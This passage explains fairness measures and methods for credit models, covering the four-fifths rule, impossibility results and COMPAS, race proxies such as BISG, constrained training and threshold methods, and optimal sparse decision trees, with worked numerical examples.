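Here d measures how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the loan. The condition could protect someone whose bad treatment is hidden by a group average, but Hardt and colleagues point out that d is difficult to define. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a borrower who earns $40,000 and has held her job for eight years is similar to one who earns $50,000 and started last month. A lender that could decide this for every pair of applicants would already have settled most of its credit policy.

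### The four-fifths threshold

The floor of 0.80 comes from US employment law. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are part of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC, 2024). The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

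The guidelines make this a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. These exceptions matter because a fixed ratio is a poor test when applied to samples. According to *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, it misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags practices that are not discriminatory. The result also depends on which outcome the lender counts. If it approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold, but the lender refuses members of the second group five times as often.

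The threshold is losing its official standing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations, and the EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but that the EEOC had not yet issued one. The guidelines cover employment and never bound lenders, who borrowed 0.80 as a convention. A later section covers the law that applies to lenders.

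### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group 1, 50% would repay, and in group 2, 25% would. The lender's model has a true positive rate and a precision of 0.8 in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 200 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 50 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 50 |
| Would default, refused | 400 | 700 |
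| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. It fails equalized odds, because applicants who would default are three times as likely to get a loan if they are in group 1 than if they are in group 2. Its approval-rate ratio is 0.5, far below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

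No other result was possible. Let p be the share of a group who would repay. As a proportion of all its applicants, the lender approves TPR × p who would repay and FPR × (1 − p) who would default. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Solving for the false positive rate gives an identity from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

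FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group 1 and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.067 for group 2. The approval rate is p × TPR/PPV, which equals p here because TPR and PPV are both 0.8, so the lender approves 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 2.

If the groups repay at different rates, a model with equal precision must therefore have unequal true positive rates, unequal false positive rates, or both. The identity allows an exception when precision is 1, because then no approved applicant defaults and both false positive rates are zero. Even then, if precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups, approval rates are proportional to repayment rates, so the approval-rate ratio here remains 0.5 however accurate the model becomes.

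### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict drew wide attention through COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. A positive prediction here means that the defendant is expected to reoffend, so a false positive harms the defendant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk, and that Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to be rated low risk. It concluded that the tool was biased.

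Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and a separate group of critics showed that it was well calibrated. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both sides' figures. Among defendants rated high risk, similar shares of each race reoffended, as long as the cut-off was 4 or higher on the ten-point scale. Error rates differed between races at every cut-off, including the 7 that some critics preferred.

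In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were therefore 1.04 and 0.64. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders as high risk.

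Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no labels. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for probability scores. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. It can approximately meet them only if one of these exceptions approximately holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the tool with a judge's own estimates would not avoid the conflict.

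### What choosing a measure commits a lender to

The best argument for requiring equal approval rates is that the condition does not depend on recorded outcomes, which may reflect unfair treatment. If earlier lenders charged group 2 higher interest and some of its members defaulted as a result, a measure that takes the 25% repayment rate as given perpetuates the effect of that interest. Chouldechova thinks the condition suits hiring and admissions, where organisations may want or be obliged to accept the same proportion of each group, but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

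Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can equalise approval rates by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can happen without bad intent if the lender has few records for the second group. The condition also rules out a perfect model. In the example, such a model would approve 500 people from group 1 and 250 from group 2, again a ratio of 0.5. To reach 0.80 while still approving 500 from group 1, the lender would have to approve 400 from group 2. At least 150 of them would default, which harms the borrowers as well as the lender. The lender could instead cut group 1's approvals to 312, but it would then refuse at least 188 people who would have repaid.

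Equalized odds allows a perfectly accurate model. Hardt and colleagues argue that it also moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the lender, who can reduce that burden by collecting better information. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can affect sentencing. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 0.4 for one group and 0.2 for another. Among people who would not reoffend, those in the first group would then serve 12 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 2.4 months longer on average than those in the second.

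Meeting equalized odds would lower the model's precision. If the lender raises group 2's false positive rate to 0.20 to match group 1's, it approves 150 future defaulters in group 2 instead of 50, and precision for that group falls from 0.80 to 0.57. The approval-rate ratio rises only to 0.70, still below a floor of 0.80. More loans to people who will default also may not benefit group 2 at all, which is a reason to prefer equal opportunity in lending.

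Kleinberg and colleagues argue for calibration on the grounds that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 70% meant an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in the other, a loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently by group. But calibration is a weak safeguard on its own, because a lender can achieve it by ignoring information. For example, the lender could give everyone in group 2 the group's average score of 25%. The scores would be calibrated, but the lender would refuse all 250 people in the group who would have repaid.

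For loans, equal opportunity is probably the fairness measure closest to the complaint a creditworthy applicant would make if refused. It is also among the hardest to compute, because it depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### Small groups and combined traits

The only facts these group measures use about each person are their group, the decision and the outcome. Any of these facts can be uncertain or missing, and there may be too few people to support a conclusion.

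The smallest group in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness methods for early warning systems, had 42 people in the test set. If a lender approves 20 of 42 applicants from such a group and 60% of the favoured group, the ratio of approval rates is 0.79, which is below the floor, so the model fails. One more approval would raise the ratio to 0.83, and the model would pass. For 20 approvals out of 42, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of a proportion's uncertainty, runs from 33% to 62%. Even if the favoured group's rate is exact, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.56 and 1.04. True positive rates are even less certain, because they are calculated only from the applicants who would repay. If only ten of the 42 would, each of them moves the rate by ten percentage points. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) found such jumps in accuracy,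 precision and recall, and warned that they can make comparisons between groups misleading.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that ignoring the sampling uncertainty in a fairness measurement causes false alarms in small groups and can hide small but real differences in large ones. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the records, but according to the paper, this method also becomes unreliable in extremely small groups.

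A lender has good reason to check groups defined by several traits, even though they make the shortage worse. Suppose it approves 60% of white women and Black men but only 40% of white men and Black women, and all four groups are the same size. The approval rate is 50% for each race and 50% for each sex, so neither comparison shows a gap. But five racial groups, two sexes and five age bands make 50 combinations, so a validation set of 1,000 applicants averages only 20 people in each.

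The software toolbox *meval* (2025) lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many traits they combine. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes keeping the small groups but counting only the statistically significant part of each gap, then averaging over all groups. Both approaches reduce false alarms, but neither shows that the small groups are treated fairly. A group of 20 can have a large gap that adds nothing to the average, because so few records rarely produce a significant result. A lender can get more records by pooling several years of decisions, as the employment guidelines allow, if its model and applicants have not changed much.

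### Outcomes missing for refused applicants

The table for groups 1 and 2 shows how many refused applicants would have repaid, which no lender knows. In group 2, the lender approved 250 applicants, and 200 of them repaid. It can calculate the approval rate and the precision, but not the true positive rate. If none of the 750 refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 200/200, or 1. If all of them would have, it is 200/950, or 0.21. For group 1, the range is 0.44 to 1. The lender therefore cannot tell from its records which group's creditworthy applicants are less likely to be approved.

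A candidate model's precision is partly unknown if it approves people whom the current model refused, because there is no record of whether they would have repaid. A true positive rate calculated from past loans covers only people whom an earlier model or loan officer approved. If that earlier process accepted only the strongest applicants from group 2, nearly any candidate model will appear to have a high true positive rate for the group, even one that would refuse many slightly weaker applicants who would also have repaid.

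Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants from those of similar approved applicants, a method called reject inference. This works only if refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded features. That assumption is doubtful where loan officers also relied on information they did not record.

Random approvals give better evidence. If the lender approves 75 of the 750 refused applicants in group 2 at random, on average 5 would repay and 70 would default. If exactly 5 repay, the Wilson interval implies that between about 22 and 110 of the 750 would have repaid, which narrows the range for the true positive rate from 0.21–1 to about 0.65–0.90. However, 70 defaults would be expensive. The lender could reduce its losses by sampling mostly from applicants just below the cut-off and weighting the results, but it would then learn less about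 those further below it.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, except for mortgages. Even mortgage applicants need not answer, and *STRATA* (2025) notes that race is missing from a substantial share of mortgage records. Employers' data may also shrink, because in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending its mandatory workforce reports. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers in ten job categories (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). These reports don't cover applicants, so they never gave selection rates directly.

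Lenders and regulators therefore estimate race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of everyone in the census with the applicant's surname, and adjusts it for where she lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. She lives in an area that holds three times as large a share of the country's white population as of its Black population. Her probability of being Black is then 0.6 × 1/(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3), or one third. A variant called BIFSG also uses her first name.

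Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, giving each voter the most probable label. This labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black. Each labelled group therefore includes voters of different races, which makes the groups look more alike.

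The effect is large enough to change which model a lender chooses. Model A in the five-model table has approval rates of 60% and 42.6%, a ratio of 0.71. Suppose the favoured group is white and the other is Black, and the race labels contain the same errors as in North Carolina. If mislabelled applicants are approved as often as others of their true race, the lender would see approval rates of 58.1% and 46.5%. The ratio would appear to be 0.801, so model A would pass the 0.80 floor.

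Mislabelled people often differ from others of their race, which can make the estimated gap too large instead of too small. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Mixing the two groups alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but with estimated race it was $3.42. Both the labels and the premiums depended on where people lived, so the labels picked up differences between neighbourhoods as well as between races. This data set probably shows an extreme version of the problem, because the premiums varied only by postcode, age and sex. A credit model that uses more information about each applicant may be less affected.

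Instead of assigning each applicant to one race, many analysts weight her by her estimated probability of belonging to each, but this does not remove the bias. For example, suppose a lender has two equally large sets of applicants, all Black or white, and each applicant has an 80% probability of being Black in the first set and 20% in the second. If the true approval rates in both sets are 60% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, the lender approves 44% of the first set and 56% of the second. Weighting then gives estimated approval rates of 53.6% for white applicants and 46.4% for Black applicants, a gap of about 7 points instead of 20.

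In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) instead fit a regression of approval on the probabilities. In this example, the regression line passes through the two points, 44% at a probability of 0.8 and 56% at 0.2. Extending the line to 0 and 1 recovers the true rates of 60% and 40%. In a test based on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, their method cut the typical error in the Black–white approval-rate ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. They had also improved the starting probabilities by taking income into account, so not all of the reduction came from the regression.

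The regression assumes that surname and address are related to approval only through race. This assumption fails if a lender prefers certain neighbourhoods. Fisher and colleagues suggest using the surname alone in that case, which gives less precise estimates. But *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that a woman who takes her husband's surname is then assigned the racial statistics of his name. If women in interracial marriages differ from others of their race in the outcome under study, the errors do not average out, however many records there are. For a lender, this could distort the figures for Black or Hispanic women in particular, groups that checks by race or sex alone already tend to miss.

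## Building models that meet a fairness condition

A lender may find that none of its candidate models meets its fairness constraint, and it then has to build one that does. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) trained many models to choose 500 people in a Kansas county for mental health outreach, and every model had a significant racial disparity.

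Developers can make a model meet a fairness condition by changing the data before training (pre-processing), changing the training itself (in-processing), or keeping the finished model and changing the approval thresholds (post-processing). *Where to Intervene?* (2026) benchmarks methods of all three kinds on synthetic data designed to protect privacy.

### Changing the data

Suppose the lender's records cover 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups. In group 1, 500 repaid, but in group 2 only 250 did. A model trained on these records will probably favour group 1, if only through features such as postal code. Kamiran and Calders proposed weighting the records so that group and outcome are unrelated:

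weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Each repaid loan in group 2 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.375/0.125 = 1.5, so the group's 250 repaid loans count as 375. Each default in group 2 gets a weight of 0.83, and in group 1 the weights are 0.75 for repaid loans and 1.25 for defaults. With these weights, both groups have a repayment rate of 37.5%.

The same researchers also proposed relabelling. The lender trains an ordinary model, finds the borrowers closest to its cut-off, and changes enough of their recorded outcomes to remove the disparity. It then trains the final model on the altered records.

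Methods that change the data work with any type of model and can help meet privacy rules, according to *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025). But they influence the model only indirectly. For example, borrowers with high incomes still repay more often after reweighting. If fewer members of group 2 have high incomes, a model that relies on income will approve fewer of them.

### Changing the training

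*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) applies the fairness condition during training. Its method turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs, so it works with logistic regression, boosted trees or any other model whose training algorithm can give some records more weight than others.

The lender first writes its condition as a set of limits. For equal approval rates, the problem might be:

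minimise error(h), subject to |approval rate in group g − overall approval rate| ≤ 0.02 for every group g

Here h is the model. Each limit splits into two, one to keep a rate from being too high and one to keep it from being too low. Equal opportunity and equalized odds can be written in the same form. The lender can also write a minimum approval-rate ratio of 0.80 this way, as 0.8 × (rate in group 1) − (rate in group 2) ≤ 0. Predictive parity and calibration don't fit this form because they concern the people whom the model approves or gives the same score, and those people change when the model changes.

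The next step combines error and limits in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σ λₖ × (disparityₖ(h) − limitₖ)

Each λₖ is a penalty weight, zero or higher, for exceeding limit k. The penalty in the first section also had a weight, but it stayed at 0.03, so the least fair model was still chosen. Agarwal and colleagues let the weights rise by treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses models to make L small and the other chooses weights, up to some maximum, to make L large. The second player gains by raising the weight on any limit that the first has exceeded. When neither can gain by changing strategy, the first player's strategy has the lowest error possible within the limits, apart from a small margin that depends on the maximum weight.

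The algorithm approaches this balance in rounds. All penalties start equal, so the penalties for a disparity that is too high or too low cancel out, and the first model is trained as if there were no fairness condition. The algorithm measures that model's disparities, raises the penalties for the limits the model exceeded, lowers the others and trains again. After each round it averages the models and the penalties so far. It stops when neither player could improve on its average by more than a chosen tolerance.

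The prices enter the training as weights on the records. With two groups of equal size, they reduce to a single number, δ. Approving anyone from group 1 costs δ extra, and approving anyone from group 2 costs δ less. Let δ be 0.2, and let a wrong prediction cost 1. For a group 2 borrower who repaid, refusal costs 1 and approval costs −0.2. The difference of 1.2 becomes the weight of that record. The other weights follow in the same way:

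| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Group 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If δ rises above 1, refusing a group 2 borrower who defaulted carries a larger penalty than approving him, so the algorithm relabels his record as one to approve.

These weights change who gets a loan. Approving an applicant from group 2 who has probability p of repaying is better than rejecting her if 1.2p > 0.8(1 − p), which means p > 0.4. For group 1 the same calculation gives p > 0.6. If group is one of the model's inputs, training with these weights therefore has much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. Otherwise, the model can only approximate that effect through features associated with group. The lender then needs to know each borrower's group during training, but not when it decides on new applicants.

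Agarwal and colleagues prove that the result comes close to the lowest error possible under the limits. How well each limit holds for new applicants depends on how many records the lender has for the relevant group. The sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of that number, so it is about ten times larger for a group with 100 records than for one with 10,000.

### Random mixtures of models

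The algorithm returns a mixture of the models from all its rounds, and the lender draws one of them at random for each applicant. A mixture can have a lower error than any single model that meets the fairness condition. Suppose the approval rates of two groups may differ by at most 0.05. One model has an error of 0.140 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.150 and a gap of 0.02. Only the second meets the limit. If the lender uses the first for a random 37.5% of applicants and the second for the rest, the gap is 0.05 and the error falls to 0.146.

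An applicant whom the first model approves and the second refuses has a 37.5% chance of getting a loan. She might get a different decision if she applied again, and so might someone else with an identical record. If the lender refuses her, it might cite excessive debt even though it has approved someone with exactly the same debt.

Both applicants had the same chance, which is all that individual fairness requires. People sometimes accept lotteries for scarce goods, such as places at a popular school, when nobody has a better claim. But this lender isn't short of loans. It draws lots because the mixture has a slightly lower average error, a reason that gives the refused applicant nothing to correct or contest.

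Agarwal and colleagues also describe a version that produces a single fixed model. The lender trains one model for each of a range of δ values and chooses among them by error and disparity, as in ordinary model selection with δ as one more setting. On test data, the single model performed very similarly to the mixture. To equalize approval rates between two groups, the search varies one number. With four groups, it must vary three, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider impractical.

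### Changing the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and choose a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 applicants from each group into five bands by their estimated chance of repaying, and the estimates are accurate for both groups. The lender has learned or estimated how many would repay.

| Chance of repaying | Group 1 applicants | Would repay | Group 2 applicants | Would repay |
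|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 50 | 45 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 100 | 70 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 90 | 45 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 70 | 21 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 690 | 69 |

If a default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, the lender makes money on applicants with more than a 60% chance of repaying. With a single threshold, it approves the top two bands. Those bands include 320 of the 500 creditworthy applicants in group 1 (64%), but only 115 of the 250 in group 2 (46%).

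To meet equal opportunity, the lender can lower group 2's threshold to 50%. It then approves 160 of that group's 250 creditworthy applicants, or 64%, the same rate as in group 1. Of the 90 additional borrowers, 45 repay and 45 default, and total profit falls by about 9%. Equalizing the two groups' rates at any other level would reduce profit by more.

Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among future defaulters. The most profitable way to meet it here is to approve 36% of creditworthy applicants and 4% of future defaulters in each group. In group 1, the lender does this by approving only the top band. In group 2, no threshold gives both rates, so the lender could approve the top band, plus a random half of the 70% band and 20 randomly chosen people from the 90 in the 50% band. Profit is then 26% lower than with the single threshold.

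The general solution uses two thresholds in a group. The lender approves everyone who scores above the upper threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random in between. Equalized odds may therefore lead the lender to treat identical applicants differently, as a mixture of models does. Equal opportunity avoids this if the scores are fine-grained enough for the lender to match the rates exactly.

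Hardt and colleagues applied these rules to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. They assumed a lender that profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding serious arrears on any account. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but creditworthy Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than other creditworthy applicants. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit, equalized odds 80.2% and equal approval rates 69.8%.

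They also prove that thresholds are the best way to meet these conditions if the score is the best possible prediction from the applicant's features and group. If the score is close to the best possible, so is the result. The lender can set the thresholds without retraining the model, but it must know each applicant's group when it decides. Using race this way raises legal problems for US lenders, which a later section covers.

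### Comparing the methods

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighting, relabelling and thresholds on four data sets of 7,918 to 60,420 records. The models predicted income, reoffending, and whether people passed the bar exam or had a prestigious occupation. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger for occupations. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity, and relabelling frequently produced models that were not on the Pareto front. Thresholds removed the disparity almost entirely but sometimes led to more errors than the reductions method, which overall did as well as or better than the others.

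Such rankings can change with the experimental setup. Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared fairness methods on several benchmark data sets and found that the results were sensitive to how they split the data into training and test sets, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) recounts. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the variability in earlier studies often arose because researchers hadn't tuned the models' hyperparameters. It also reports that data cleaning can change how well a method works.

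The largest of these comparisons, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), favours the threshold method. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier studies made two mistakes. Those studies required exact equality from the threshold method while allowing other methods small violations, and they compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could win merely because its model predicted better.

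To correct the first mistake, Cruz and Hardt worked out how to set thresholds for any permitted gap in error rates. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", in which they take the scores of a model trained for fairness and choose new thresholds that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the scores are, so they can compare all models on equal terms. They then set fair thresholds for the model with the most accurate scores.

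Researchers trained 11,000 models in 11 evaluations on six data sets. Most of the evaluations used US census data, with 600,000 to 2.3 million records for each task. In each evaluation, they combined four types of model with five fairness methods where possible, and tried 50 random settings of every combination. At every level of fairness, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model made it at least as accurate as all the other models, within statistical error. Training boosted trees with the reductions method took about ten times as long as training them without it.

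In three of the five main census tasks, however, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing may explain why some of these methods predicted better. A lender might therefore include such models among its candidates and still set the thresholds afterwards. Cruz and Hardt also show an example in which allowing a gap of 0.05 removes the need for random decisions, which answers much of the objection to equalized odds.

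Cruz and Hardt's result is strong evidence when the data set is a large table, the aim is to equalise error rates, and the lender may use group membership. It does not show which method is best for a lender that can't use group membership or has only a few hundred records from one group. They left out two popular benchmarks, COMPAS because its data have serious measurement problems and German Credit because it has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975.

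Most comparisons still rely on the same few data sets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies one threshold method in eight evaluations, including some on loans from the online platform Lending Club and agricultural loans from the US Small Business Administration. As the title indicates, the method can harm as well as help, so a lender needs to test it on its own applicants.

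### What fairness costs in accuracy

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, worked out how much accuracy the best possible model must give up. Let p(x) be the chance that an applicant with features x repays, and q(x) the chance that she belongs to the favoured group. For equal approval rates, the best rule is to approve her if

p(x) − c − λ × (q(x) − c′) > 0

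Here c is the ordinary threshold, c′ is a reference value for q, and λ sets how strongly fairness counts. If the lender knows an applicant's group, q(x) is 0 or 1, and the rule sets one threshold for each group. Otherwise the lender estimates it from her other features. A member of group 2 whose features are more typical of group 1 then faces a higher threshold, although the rule is meant to help her group.

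Their preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), gives a formula for the loss when the best rule involves no random decisions:

cost = average over all applicants of |p(x) − c| × (1 if fairness changes the decision, otherwise 0)

With c = 0.5, accuracy falls by twice this amount. If the fairness condition changes the decision for 5% of applicants, and their chances of repaying are all 0.05 from the threshold, accuracy falls by 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005. If their chances are all 0.30 from the threshold, it falls by 0.03. The loss of accuracy depends on how many decisions change and how far those applicants' chances of repaying are from the threshold. It tends to be large when the features that predict repayment also predict group membership.

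A fairness condition lowers accuracy only if it requires more fairness than the most accurate model already has. If the lender measures fairness by the difference between approval rates, each further step towards equal rates lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured how much meeting a fairness condition reduced accuracy in four policy settings, three of them projects with public agencies. Besides the outreach programme in Kansas, they studied housing inspections in San José, support for students likely to drop out in El Salvador, and school projects seeking donations on a US crowdfunding site. Each programme could help only a fixed number of people, properties or projects, so the researchers measured precision among those selected. To assess fairness, they compared recall (the true positive rate) across groups.

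Before any adjustment, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people, and the disparity in El Salvador between students who were old for their grade and the rest reached 250%. The researchers set thresholds for each group on earlier data and tested them on later data. The gaps in recall shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. With so few test periods, the researchers could have missed a small loss of precision, but a large one is unlikely.

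These results are compatible with the theory, under which a fairness condition reduces accuracy, but not necessarily by much. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because places were limited. Only the highest-risk people were selected, and many of those just below the cut-off also had the problem. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 40 people who have a 50% chance of returning to jail with 40 who have a 48% chance. On average, it would make 0.8 fewer correct choices, which lowers precision by 0.16 percentage points. The researchers expect larger losses where a programme has more places, or where the features predict much better for one group than for another.

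A lender may be in that position. In the five-band example, the lender had to go from applicants with a 70% chance of repaying to those with a 50% chance, and profit losses were also substantial on the 2003 credit scores. The policy projects equalised recall. This corresponds to equal opportunity, which reduced profit the least of the three group conditions on those scores. A lender that requires equal approval rates therefore can't assume its losses will be as small as those in the policy projects.

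A fairness method can raise accuracy. Cruz and Hardt found that some models trained for fairness predicted better on test data than ordinary boosted trees. Menon and Williamson's result rules out such a gain only for the best possible model, and a model trained on limited records may be much less accurate than that.

### When equality leaves everyone worse off

A lender can satisfy equalized odds by refusing everybody, because all the approval rates are then zero. No lender would choose this, but the most profitable way to meet the condition can still leave creditworthy applicants in both groups with less chance of a loan. In the five-band example, 320 creditworthy applicants in group 1 and 115 in group 2 received loans under the single threshold. Under equalized odds, creditworthy applicants in the two groups had the same approval rate, but only 180 and 90 of them received loans.

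Hardt and colleagues observed a mild form of this with the 2003 credit scores. Equalized odds forces the lender to classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. The requirement made lending more cautious, so creditworthy applicants of all groups found it slightly harder to get loans.

They reply that the lender has a reason to improve its predictions, because it now bears the cost of poor ones. This incentive is strong under equalized odds, where poor predictions for even a small group reduce the lender's profit from everyone. But applicants benefit only if better information exists and the lender pays for it, and until then they receive fewer loans.

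Equal opportunity avoids the problem in the example, since group 1 keeps its 320 loans to creditworthy applicants and group 2 gains 45. It gives the lender a similar, though weaker, incentive to improve its predictions. Equal opportunity also leads to 45 more defaults in group 2, which can harm the borrowers. A lender that wants smaller gaps in both error rates could also require the model to approve at least as many creditworthy applicants in each group as the current model does. The reductions method can handle this requirement because it amounts to a minimum true positive rate for each group. The lender would then have to close the gap by approving more people from the disadvantaged group, and would bear the cost itself.

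## Models simple enough for a person to read

A lender can build readability into training much as it does fairness. It first has to replace "a person can follow it" with properties a computer can count or check.

### Measurable forms of readability

The most obvious property of a readable model is small size, meaning that it uses few features or contains few rules or leaves. A lender can also require whole-number points, which people can add in their heads. It can require that effects add up, so that a given income contributes the same amount to the score whatever the applicant's other details. It can require that an effect run in only one direction, so that an extra late payment never lowers the predicted risk.

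*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 data sets. Because people disagree about what is readable, the study used structural proxies for readability, such as tree size. It did not rank different types of model by readability, because no objective scale compares a ten-leaf tree with a sum of ten curves.

Once the lender has chosen a measure of complexity, it can use it as a penalty:

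minimise average error + λ × complexity

If complexity is the number of leaves and λ is 0.01, another leaf is worth adding only if it prevents more than 10 errors per 1,000 records. The lender can instead use complexity as a constraint:

minimise average error, subject to complexity ≤ k

Penalizing each leaf by λ and limiting the number of leaves can give different models. Suppose the best trees with two, three and four leaves have errors of 0.200, 0.190 and 0.150. Under the penalty, the three-leaf tree beats the two-leaf tree only if λ is below 0.01, and beats the four-leaf tree only if λ is above 0.04. No value of λ selects it, but a limit of three leaves does. A developer who wants to compare the best model of every size should therefore solve the problem once for each limit, as Ustun and Rudin (2016) recommend for scorecards in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, and then choose a size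 by cross-validation.

### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree takes an applicant through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Most programs grow trees greedily. They pick the question that best separates repaid loans from defaults, repeat this within each branch, and prune the tree afterwards. This method can miss two questions that are useful only in combination. The developer also can't tell how much better another tree of the same size would have been.

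The algorithm GOSDT, from Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, finds the tree with the lowest value of

R = error + λ × number of leaves

There are too many possible trees to check one by one, so the algorithm works out which ones it can safely ignore. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past loans and λ is 0.01. The best tree found so far has four leaves and makes 120 errors, so R = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.

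The search is now building another tree, with three leaves. It has settled two of them, which contain 125 errors, and may still split the third. Even with no errors in the third leaf, R would be 0.125 + 0.03 = 0.155. This is below 0.16, but any further question would add a leaf and raise the minimum to 0.165. The search can therefore discard every larger tree that keeps those two leaves and check only the three-leaf tree.

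GOSDT applies similar reasoning to single leaves. It doesn't split a leaf with eight errors, because even a perfect split would reduce the error by only 0.008 while adding a penalty of 0.01 for the extra leaf. Identical applicants raise the minimum score further, since if five borrowers have the same recorded features, and three repaid while two defaulted, every tree gets at least two of them wrong. These rules cannot lose the best score, because they discard a tree only when another is certain to do at least as well.

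The algorithm also avoids solving the same problem twice. Asking about late payments and then income leads to the same group of borrowers as asking in the opposite order. GOSDT identifies each group by the records in it, and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best possible score for that group. It finishes when the two bounds for the full data set meet. If the lender stops it early, the remaining gap shows how far the current tree's score could be from the best possible score.

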